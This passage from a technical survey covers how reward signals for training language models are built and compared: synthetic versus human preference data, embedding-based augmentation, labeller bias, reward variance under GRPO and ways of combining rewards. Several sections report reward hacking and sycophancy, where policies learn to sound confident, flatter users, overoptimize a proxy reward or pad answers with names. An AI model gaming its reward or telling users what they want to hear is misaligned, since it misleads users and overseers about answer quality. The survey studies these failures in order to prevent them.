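The original annotators could use search engines and language models, which probably favours the methods that combine people and models. But the human guidance also improved the reward models. After eight rounds, the full method averaged 83.0 across benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for the same process without human guidance.

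Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs barely improved the reward model, whereas training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough for it to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for that earlier model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%.

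The language models that had labelled the data scored 86.0% when they voted together. They beat the best reward model on the two benchmarks of objective correctness but did worse than it on the other five. A small reward model can therefore do about as well as a panel of labelling models while using much less compute per score.

Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model also improved policies. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 40.9, compared with 34.4 when using an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new reward model's lead was smaller, at 52.3 against 49.0. Nearly three quarters of the prompts in the collection ask for information or help with code, and over 95% of the pairs are in English, so these results are weak evidence about other languages or rarer tasks.

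### What a fixed budget buys

Comparisons of human and synthetic data often use equal numbers of pairs, which ignores the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount of money on each. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. For each model, they used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. The experiment therefore tests the preference data but not a separate reward model.

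An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama wrote the synthetic conversations and posts from the viewpoint of randomly chosen personas, along with two answers to each. Filters removed about half of this text. Qwen-3-32B then compared each pair of answers 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label.

| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | $15.56 | $12.64 |
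| Labelling the pairs | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Synthetic pairs in the final set | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per synthetic pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Synthetic pairs for $1,000 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| Human pairs for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |

Nearly all the money was spent on collecting 32 votes per pair. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time for helpfulness and 88% for summaries, so using one vote per pair would have cut the cost of the data by a factor of more than 20 but made the labels somewhat noisier.

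The price of $1.30 per human-labelled pair is an estimate based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples.

GPT-OSS 20B evaluated the policies by comparing their answers with the preferred answers from human test sets. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the policy won. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars spent. By $1,000, the win rate had levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo, it fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

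Human data from HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by annotators with detailed guidelines, barely helped at budgets up to $1,000. Using 10,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $13,000, gave better results than the best achieved with synthetic data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summaries, human data never matched the best result from synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. With 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, well below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

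No synthetic run cost more than $1,000, so the $13,000 results compare human data with the best score from a much smaller synthetic budget. Buying more pairs from the same generator would probably not have helped, since the curves had already flattened. But a developer with $13,000 could pay for a stronger generator and labelling model, and the experiment did not test whether that would achieve a higher score.

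Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern with human data priced from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair, but the Skywork team put its own annotation cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with language models helping the annotators. At those prices, 10,000 pairs would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. If such pairs were as good as HelpSteer3's, human data could be competitive on helpfulness at a budget far below $13,000.

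Human preference data varies a lot in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Training on it eventually lowered the win rates of all three models tested below their untrained levels, even after the researchers restricted the data to suitable forums and removed pairs with similar scores.

Using a model as the evaluator adds some uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, GPT-OSS 20B's judgments matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the model's judgments matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time.

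The evaluation of summaries may also favour synthetic data. The instructions for labelling synthetic summaries and for evaluating the final ones both use coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria, but the evaluation instructions rank brevity and clean formatting above these. Policies trained on human summaries averaged 213 tokens per summary, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic summaries. Some of the gap in results could therefore come from the evaluator's rules about length and format.

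### Mixing human and synthetic pairs

Because of the price difference, splitting a budget evenly produces a very uneven dataset. If a share α of the money goes to human data, and a human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, then

synthetic pairs per human pair = 130 × (1 − α) / α.

With 90% of the money spent on human data, there are still 14.4 synthetic pairs for every human one. At 99%, there are 1.3.

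Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic data with a total budget of $13,000, of which 95% to 99% was spent on human data. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. On summaries, Llama's win rate was between 52% and 56% with every mixture, compared with 59% with human data alone and a peak of 72% with synthetic data alone.

A lack of synthetic data is unlikely to explain this. Even the mixture with the least synthetic data contained $130 worth, and $100 of synthetic data alone had produced most of the improvement. The human pairs therefore seem to have made the result worse. Differences in style may be one reason, because policies trained on the mixture wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, far shorter than with either source alone.

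The result is a reason not to put both kinds of pairs into one training set, but they can be combined in other ways. In Skywork-Reward-V2, the human labels showed the language models how to judge similar cases, which made the machine labels much more accurate. Another approach is to choose which pairs people should label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how well a reward model would perform under different divisions of the labelling work and picks the division with the best predicted performance. Their experiments covered reward modelling and best-of-N selection but not policy training.

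### LENS: making pairs without text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, avoid the work of writing and labelling new answers. Their method, LENS, creates embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. It starts with a small set of labelled pairs and expands it in four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turns each prompt and answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
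2. A variational autoencoder, a small network related to the encoder in VPL, compresses the embedding into a Gaussian distribution over just 16 numbers. A decoder learns to rebuild the original embedding from a sample of these.
3. LENS adds random noise to the compressed version, keeps the most plausible results and decodes them into new embeddings.
4. It pairs preferred embeddings with rejected ones, using both originals and new versions. With one new version of each answer, a single pair becomes four.

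The autoencoder's training loss penalises poor reconstructions and distributions far from a standard Gaussian. A further term pushes the distributions for preferred and rejected answers apart. This separation should be modest, because if the two are too far apart, the new pairs are too easy for the reward model to learn much from them. The reward model is a small network that takes an embedding and outputs a score.

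Adding noise could turn a good answer's embedding into one that deserves a lower score than the rejected answer's. Tao and colleagues prove a limit on this. Let r* be the best reward function that the small network could learn from unlimited data. With high probability,

new gap ≥ original gap − 2L(Gt + ε)ᵃ,

where each gap is r* for the preferred embedding minus r* for the rejected one. The size of the noise is at most t, which grows with the noise level and the number of compressed dimensions, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. The constant G limits how sharply the decoder's output can change, while L and a do the same for the reward.

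The guarantee therefore needs a smooth decoder and reward function, accurate reconstruction, little noise and a clear original preference. If the subtracted term is 1, a pair with an original gap of 2.86 is sure to keep its order, but a pair with a gap of 0.5 may not. In a test with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept their order, so about one in sixteen had the wrong label by this measure. The average gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.64.

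According to a second theorem, enough synthetic pairs will reduce the reward model's error if there are more than about 66 original pairs. The last step of its proof appears to reverse an inequality. That step requires a constant times N^0.24 to be less than 1, where N is the number of original pairs. Since N^0.24 grows with N, this holds only below the threshold. The case for LENS therefore rests on its experiments.

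The experiments began with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness and TL;DR for summaries. For each test prompt, the trained reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and an older Skywork reward model scored that answer. The table shows the average scores before and after augmentation expanded the data eightfold.

| Method | HH-RLHF: before | HH-RLHF: after | TL;DR: before | TL;DR: after |
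|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole reward model trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS did best on both datasets, even though the new text had labels from a reward model trained on more than 100,000 samples. Adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly helped, so the compression step matters. On one A100 GPU, LENS also cut the time to create the data from 3.6 hours to 0.2, and the total time from 5.2 hours to 0.4.

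The scores use the Skywork reward model as the standard of truth, so some of the gain could reflect its quirks. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead. They fine-tuned one policy on answers selected by a reward model trained with LENS, and another on answers selected by a reward model trained with synthetic text. GPT-4 preferred the LENS policy's answers 61% of the time.

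With 100 original pairs instead of 1,000, fourfold augmentation still raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. But two datasets of chat and summaries are a narrow test. LENS only creates variations on existing answers, so it can't supply information about subjects that the original pairs leave out. If those pairs never cover missed doses of medicine, for example, adding noise won't teach the reward model that doubling a dose is dangerous. The embeddings are also specific to one version of the language model, so a developer who changes that model has to recompute them.

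Developers can check synthetic text for factual errors, offensive content or a preference for long answers. LENS produces synthetic examples that nobody can read, so developers can't check whether a particular new pair makes sense, though they can still inspect the original pairs and measure the reward model's behaviour.

### What labels inherit from the labelling model

A reward model learns to predict the labelling model's choices, including the mistaken ones. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared labels from Llama-3.1-405B with human preferences. When the model chose between two answers, it agreed with people on 72.8% of summaries, 68.1% of helpfulness pairs and 60.3% of harmlessness pairs. When it scored the answers instead, agreement rose to 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%, so the way developers ask for labels can make a large difference. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people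 also disagree with one another. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between people on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF.

Random mistakes do less harm than a consistent bias. Suppose the labelling model prefers answer A to answer B with a probability of 0.88, a score difference of 2. If 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, the probability falls to 0.80 and the difference to 1.4, but A still comes out ahead. A bias instead adds to the score of any answer with the favoured feature. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through the effect for human annotators, and the same arithmetic applies to models. If p is the probability without the bias and q the probability with it, the score difference shifts by

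log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p)).

Raising a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 increases the reward difference by 0.12. If the rollouts are otherwise equal, GRPO's rescaling turns even this small bonus for a confident tone into a full-sized advantage, and the policy learns to sound confident. Taking 32 votes per pair doesn't solve this, because voting averages out random variation but keeps any preference the votes share.

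*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language model graders on answers that differed in features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models and graders preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features, their choices conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases. The researchers also looked for the source of these biases in the training data of widely used reward models and concluded that standard training can magnify small patterns in the data.

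Preference rankings guided by written principles can still contain an unwanted preference. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models rank answers with guidance from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then fitted a weighted sum of rubric scores to the rankings. The fitted reward contained an incentive for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which was visible because each behaviour had its own weight. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics they had not trained on.

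In a separate experiment, Gaebler and colleagues trained reward models on gender-biased labels. Conventional reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rewards based only on rubric scores passed on much less of it. A conventional reward model can use any feature of the text that predicts the labels, including features its developers would never have put in a rubric.

Inherited preferences can also distort evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favour policies trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model, such as one in the same family. A policy can then seem to improve because it has picked up habits the judge shares. Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their generator, labelling model and evaluator from three different families.

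## Why the best reward changes with the task, the model and the length of training

Every kind of reward described so far works well in some settings and badly in others. The argument that no single kind can be best everywhere rests on four claims: tasks differ in how much of an answer a program can check, the best reward depends on the policy, longer training exposes more of a reward's errors, and which method uses the fewest resources depends on how many answers need scores. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others.

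### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Comparisons of checkers and reward models usually change the prompts as well as the reward, because developers use checkers on mathematics problems and reward models on chat. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests.

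A rule-based checker scored the mathematics answers in one run, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored them in another. For the multi-subject questions, either a small grader compared final answers with the reference or the same reward model scored the responses. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them.

In the table, AIME is a hard mathematics competition and MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The last two columns are win rates in open-ended chat, as judged by another language model.

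| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 (%) | AIME (%) | MBPP (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Multi-subject, grader | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-subject, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
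| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On the mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model lowered the score by one point on MATH-500 and about two on AIME. The policy trained only on chat also scored within a point of the policy trained with the checker on MATH-500, although its reward never used a correct answer. Better formatting explains little of this, since the share of MATH-500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%.

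The reverse substitution failed, as training with rewards for a correct final answer left the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at 35% or below. More data of the same kind did not help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with the same small grader on 46 times as many multi-subject prompts, reached only 30%. With the reward model, the win rate rose from 34% to 61% as the prompts became more open-ended. Win rates were much lower with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the chat-trained policy was still well ahead.

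A strong reward model can nearly replace a checker in mathematics, although a checker can't replace a reward model in chat. The checker's remaining advantages may not be robust. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, chat training beat the checker on AIME (15.7% against 13.5%), and the reward model slightly beat the checker on MBPP when both used mathematics prompts.

These runs lasted only 60 updates and started from a model that had not yet learned to answer questions well. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH-500 score to 76.4%, so much of the gain may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. A checker could matter more in a longer run, once the model has to learn to solve problems it could not solve before. The reward model may also have learned from its preference data to recognise correct reasoning, which a weaker reward model might not do.

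### Judging correctness and judging preference

A similar division between tasks applies to graders. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter grader to reason about a pair of answers in two ways. In the breadth style, it compares the answers on many criteria. In the depth style, it works out its own solution, then uses it to judge the answers on a few criteria.

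The two styles make different mistakes. When a user asked in Japanese about relations between Afghanistan and Pakistan, the breadth grader correctly preferred an answer in Japanese, while the depth grader chose a more detailed one in English. On a chemistry question, the depth grader worked out which reaction was most likely and chose the right answer, while the breadth grader preferred a longer answer with the wrong reaction.

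Zhang and colleagues regrouped the pairs in five benchmarks into questions of preference and questions of correctness. They tested each grader after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts.

| Reasoning style | Preference, fine-tuned (%) | Correctness, fine-tuned (%) | Preference, after RL (%) | Correctness, after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
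| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Both | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Judging preference and judging correctness call for different reasoning, but one grader can learn both. After fine-tuning, breadth of reasoning helped with preference and hurt correctness, while depth did the opposite. Reinforcement learning removed most of this trade-off. Depth caught up with breadth on preference, and the grader trained in both styles scored highest on both preference and correctness. That grader also learned when to use each style, with the share of its judgements in the intended style rising from 73% to 95%.

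### Why a benchmark winner can train a worse policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the evidence that the best reward depends on the policy. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested 113 reward models on it and used each to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87, so the benchmark predicts best-of-N performance well.

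A reward model's benchmark score was a much weaker guide to how well it worked in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they were built from the same line of models as the policy. Others, built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, produced clearly worse policies despite their high benchmark scores. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

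Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both developed from the Llama 3.1 base model, and all 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer. The experiment therefore shows that even a small difference in lineage can matter, but it doesn't test reward models from an entirely different family.

Yin and colleagues found no penalty for using a reward model from a different family than the policy when they trained their Qwen policy on chat. They compared three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. A 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama and a 4-billion-parameter model built on Qwen gave almost the same AlpacaEval 2 win rates, 54.0% and 53.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the highest, 61.2%. The Skywork reward models were trained on millions of pairs of answers written by many different models, which may have made them less sensitive to which model wrote an answer. A developer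 without such a reward model can follow Malik and colleagues' advice to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own family.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a grader's accuracy helps more in selecting answers than in training. Their best grader averaged 79.4% on the five benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for an existing grader, FARE-8B. When each grader picked the best of ten answers on the MATH set, accuracy was 43.2% with the new grader and 35.2% with FARE-8B. When each labelled pairs for DPO, the resulting policies' average win rates in chat were 12.1% with the new grader and 12.0% with FARE-8B.

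### Reward variance with four answers

The spacing of a reward model's scores partly explains this gap between accuracy and training results. Razin and colleagues measure this spacing with reward variance, the average squared difference between the score of each answer the policy is likely to write and the mean score of those answers.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers, A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst. One reward model, which we call flat, ranks all four correctly. A second, which we call steep, swaps B and C.

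| Answer | Flat reward model | Steep reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Variance | 0.000125 | 0.14 |

In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, called a logit, and one update changes it by

learning rate × probability of the answer × (its reward − mean reward).

With a learning rate of 1, the flat reward model raises A's logit by 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.004, and the steep one raises it by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. After one update, the probability of A goes from 25% to 25.1% with the flat reward model and to 28.9% with the steep one, so the steep model improves the policy much faster even though it is less accurate.

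Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For an ordinary language model, the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold.

They also tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They made a flat but perfectly accurate reward by shrinking the true scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. This reward improved the policy more slowly than ordinary reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Across all the rewards tested, the correlation between variance and true improvement after one epoch was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. In another experiment, where the ordinary reward models all had similar variances,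 neither measure predicted much.

### What survives GRPO's rescaling

These experiments use RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does both. If a group contains each of the four answers once, GRPO gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 with the flat reward model, and +1.60, −0.53, 0 and −1.07 with the steep one. The steep model's advantage for A was 40 times the flat model's before the division, but is only 1.2 times as large after it. The flat model is now better for training, because only it orders B and C correctly.

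GRPO would also undo the thousandfold shrinking, because multiplying every score for a prompt by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. Razin and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with GRPO. Their theorem describes training without this rescaling, so its conclusion about slow progress does not directly apply to GRPO.

Part of the effect remains when the reward only records whether an answer is right or wrong. Bay and Yearick show that without the division, the update is proportional to the variance of the rewards, and with it, to their standard deviation. If everything else is equal, a problem that the policy solves half the time therefore produces a larger update than one it solves 5% of the time, by a factor of 5.3 without the division and 2.3 with it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt.

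For reward models with finely graded scores, the rescaling replaces slow learning with noisy learning. Suppose each score in the four-answer example contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The flat reward model puts any two neighbouring answers in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and GRPO magnifies those mistakes. The steep reward model is hardly affected, because its scores are at least 0.2 apart. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved chat quality and the variety of answers when a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

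*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related problem with agents, which are policies that act over many steps. The agents earned a small bonus for predicting their next observation. When this bonus accounted for most of the variation in reward within a group, the division cancelled the small coefficient meant to limit it. Some advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, and training collapsed.

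Some developers deal with low reward variance by choosing prompts instead of changing the formula. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that the task's contribution to the update shrinks as reward variance falls, while the contribution of the KL penalty and similar terms stays constant. On low-variance prompts, those terms can dominate and push the policy towards stock reasoning that ignores the question. Keeping only the prompts with the most varied rewards improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

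The best reward can still depend on the policy under GRPO. Suppose a different policy writes only B and C. The steep reward model now gives the worse answer an advantage of +1 and the better one −1, while the flat reward model ranks them correctly. A reward model's mistakes affect training only when they involve answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can help one policy and harm another.

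Razin and colleagues found some evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy when they trained three small policies using GRPO and four public reward models. Pythia-1B improved most with the reward model that had the lowest variance, which raised the true reward by 0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a different reward model was narrowly the best. For the third policy, the differences were within the margin of error. These runs sampled only two answers per prompt, so GRPO's advantages were always +1 and −1 unless the scores were equal. The size of the gap between the scores therefore had no effect, and the runs provide little evidence about variance in larger groups.

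### Longer training exposes more errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) provides the best-known measurements of what happens as a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the study used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models were trained on those labels. As best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning raised the proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

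Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the change in the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α describes how quickly the score improves at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It is back at its starting value at d = 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies reached higher peaks.

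More recent experiments show the same gap between the two scores. Razin and colleagues trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters against four public reward models. Training with the least accurate one raised that model's score by 0.87 and the true reward by 0.24. Training with a more accurate one raised its score by only 0.42 but the true reward by 0.27. The policy also tended to move less from its starting point to reach a given true reward when the reward model was accurate.

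The length of training can change which reward is best. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model with high variance sometimes raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs, the gains from the imperfect reward model levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. A developer who compares rewards in short runs could therefore choose one that does worse in a long run.

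A strong reward can keep performance from declining before training ends. Yin and colleagues used no KL penalty, yet the chat win rate kept rising as they increased training from 15 updates on 1,000 prompts to 60 updates on 5,000. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, performance on HealthBench peaked later with the strong grader.

### The cheapest method depends on volume

The cost of a reward has three parts:

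total cost = set-up cost + cost per prompt × prompts + cost per score × rollouts.

Preference data for a reward model is a set-up cost. Reference answers, unit tests and prompt-specific rubrics add a cost for each prompt, and graders add a cost for each rollout. Training for more epochs on the same prompts spreads the set-up and per-prompt costs over more rollouts, but it does not reduce the cost of grading each one.

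Suppose a developer can spend $1,000 either on synthetic pairs for a reward model or on a grader. At the prices that Plesner and colleagues listed, $1,000 covers grading about 7,500 medical answers with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a tenth of one of their training runs. With Gemma 4 26B, it covers about 2.2 million answers, enough for 23 runs. The reward model is therefore much cheaper than Opus within a single run, but it might never pay for itself compared with Gemma. This comparison leaves out the cost of training and running the reward model, and it assumes that the scores are equally useful.

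Setting up a reward model can also take almost no work, because developers can download a public one. The main burden is then the time it takes to score the answers. On the same mathematics prompts, Yin and colleagues' training took 2.6 hours with the checker and 3.0 hours with the reward model, on eight graphics cards. The difference is about 0.2 seconds of one card's time for each of roughly 61,000 answers, though some of it may come from the policies writing answers of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues' graders need more computation per verdict, because they write 700 to 800 tokens before choosing an answer.

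Which method is cheapest therefore depends on volume, but the differences are sometimes too small to matter. A 15% longer run is worthwhile if the reward model also improves chat, but not if the developer only wants short numerical answers.

### Whether rubrics already include every other reward

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a program check is a rubric with one criterion. If so, it seems that rubrics are the general method and that comparing them with checkers is a mistake.

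The mathematics is right, but it does not specify how to decide whether an answer meets the criterion. A string comparison and a language model can apply the same one-line rubric, but they make different errors and need different amounts of compute.

The argument also gives a developer no reason to prefer one reward over another, because it applies to all of them. Gunjal and colleagues note that a criterion can have a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Any reward between 0 and 1 is then a rubric with a single criterion, including the rescaled output of a reward model or the probability of a reference answer. Writing rewards in the same form makes them easier to compare and combine, but it doesn't change their cost or error rate.

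### Whether better graders will make the choice unnecessary

A more serious objection is that graders keep getting cheaper and more accurate, so one good grader will eventually be the best choice for almost every task. Several results support this. Zhang and colleagues' grader with both reasoning styles beat the specialised ones on preference and on correctness. In the same tests, the general-purpose model Gemini-3-Flash averaged 87.2%, nearly eight points more than Zhang and colleagues' grader, without any training on their data. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric improved the accuracy of graders of every size, especially the smallest, which narrows the gap between cheap and expensive graders. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, some cheap graders already trained policies almost as well as the best one.

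If this continues, the compute needed for scoring will matter much less in the choice of reward. The policy has to generate every rollout anyway, so once scoring takes a small fraction of that time, making it faster saves little. The difference between tasks will also matter less if one grader can both check a calculation and judge the tone of a letter.

Better graders would still need some information about each user to serve people with different tastes. A program's behaviour can also be hard to predict from its text. A grader could run the unit tests itself, but the most reliable part of the reward would then still come from a checker. Accurate grading also can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important, as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

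Policies are improving too, so graders will have to stay accurate on the outputs of stronger policies, including ones trained for thousands of steps against the same graders' judgments.

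## Combining several kinds of reward in one training run

Using more than one reward in the same run helps when the rewards make different mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a reward model on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to verify. The checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 31.6% of the correct ones. With a low threshold for acceptance, the reward model rejected only 8.3% of the correct answers but accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. Whether a combination keeps the strengths of both depends on how it joins the scores.

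### A different reward for each kind of prompt

The simplest design sorts the prompts by type and gives each type its own reward. Chen, Lin and colleagues did this with about a million science questions in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). A rule-based checker scored the 461,000 questions whose reference answer was a number, a formula or a multiple-choice letter. For the other 545,000, OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics averaging 14.5 criteria, and a 4-billion-parameter grader applied them during training.

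GRPO suits this design because it compares only rollouts for the same prompt. It never compares a checker's score of 1 on one question with a rubric score of 0.7 on another, so the two scales don't have to match.

The rubric survey by Chen, Han and colleagues cites this work as evidence that combining the two signals works better than using either alone. The trained model's main result, 63.2% on GPQA-Diamond, does not measure that benefit, because the researchers also changed the supervised fine-tuning and the order of the training questions.

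The proportions of the mixture matter too. Yin and colleagues used a reward model for every prompt and drew half the prompts from chat and half from mathematics. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.0%, nearly three quarters of the way from the result with mathematics alone to the result with chat alone.

Sorting by prompt does not help with the syrup question, which is only partly verifiable and so needs several scores for the same answer.

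### How an added score can favour a wrong answer

The obvious way to join two scores is to add them:

reward = correctness + w × style,

where correctness is 0 or 1, style lies between 0 and 1, and w is a weight. Suppose one answer to the syrup question gives the right volume in a bare sentence and has a style score of 0.2. Another gives the wrong volume in a friendly, well-organised explanation and has a style score of 0.9. If w is 2, the right answer earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the wrong one earns 0 + 1.8 = 1.8.

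In a GRPO group with two rollouts of each kind, the right answers get advantages of −1 and the wrong ones +1. The update therefore makes the correct volume less likely, even though the checker made no mistake.

A smaller weight prevents this. The wrong answer wins only if w × (0.9 − 0.2) is more than 1, which requires the weight w to be above 1.43. With a weight below 1, no difference in style can outweigh correctness. But this holds only if the style score has fixed limits, and a reward model's raw output has none. In one of Tao, Kulikov and colleagues' runs, the average reward model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, so a weight that is safe at the start may not be safe later.

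The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. Chen, Lin and colleagues treat a correct final answer as one item in a weighted average and give it a dominant weight. They write that meeting other criteria cannot make up for a wrong final answer, but this is strictly true only if the final answer's weight exceeds the other weights combined.

Scores can still cancel out after they are put on the same scale. Chen, Han and colleagues describe PAPO, a method that normalises each kind of score within the group before adding them, so that the one with the largest spread doesn't dominate. In the syrup example, the right answers would get +1 for correctness and −1 for style, and the wrong answers would get the reverse. With equal weights, every total would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

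### Using correctness as a gate

A gate lets the style score count only if the answer is correct:

reward = correctness × (1 + w × style).

When w is 2, the right answer still gets a reward of 1.4, but the wrong one now gets 0. The right answer ranks higher whatever the weight or style score, and the two right answers in the group each get an advantage of +1.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained models to answer questions from very long collections of documents. Each question requires a chain of eight steps from one Wikipedia page to another. A grader decides whether the final answer is correct, and a program measures the share of the intermediate people, places or things that the response mentions, rescaled so that the best response in the group scores 1. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.7 plus 0.3 times the rescaled share. Without this gate on correctness,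 the model could raise its reward by listing names from the documents.

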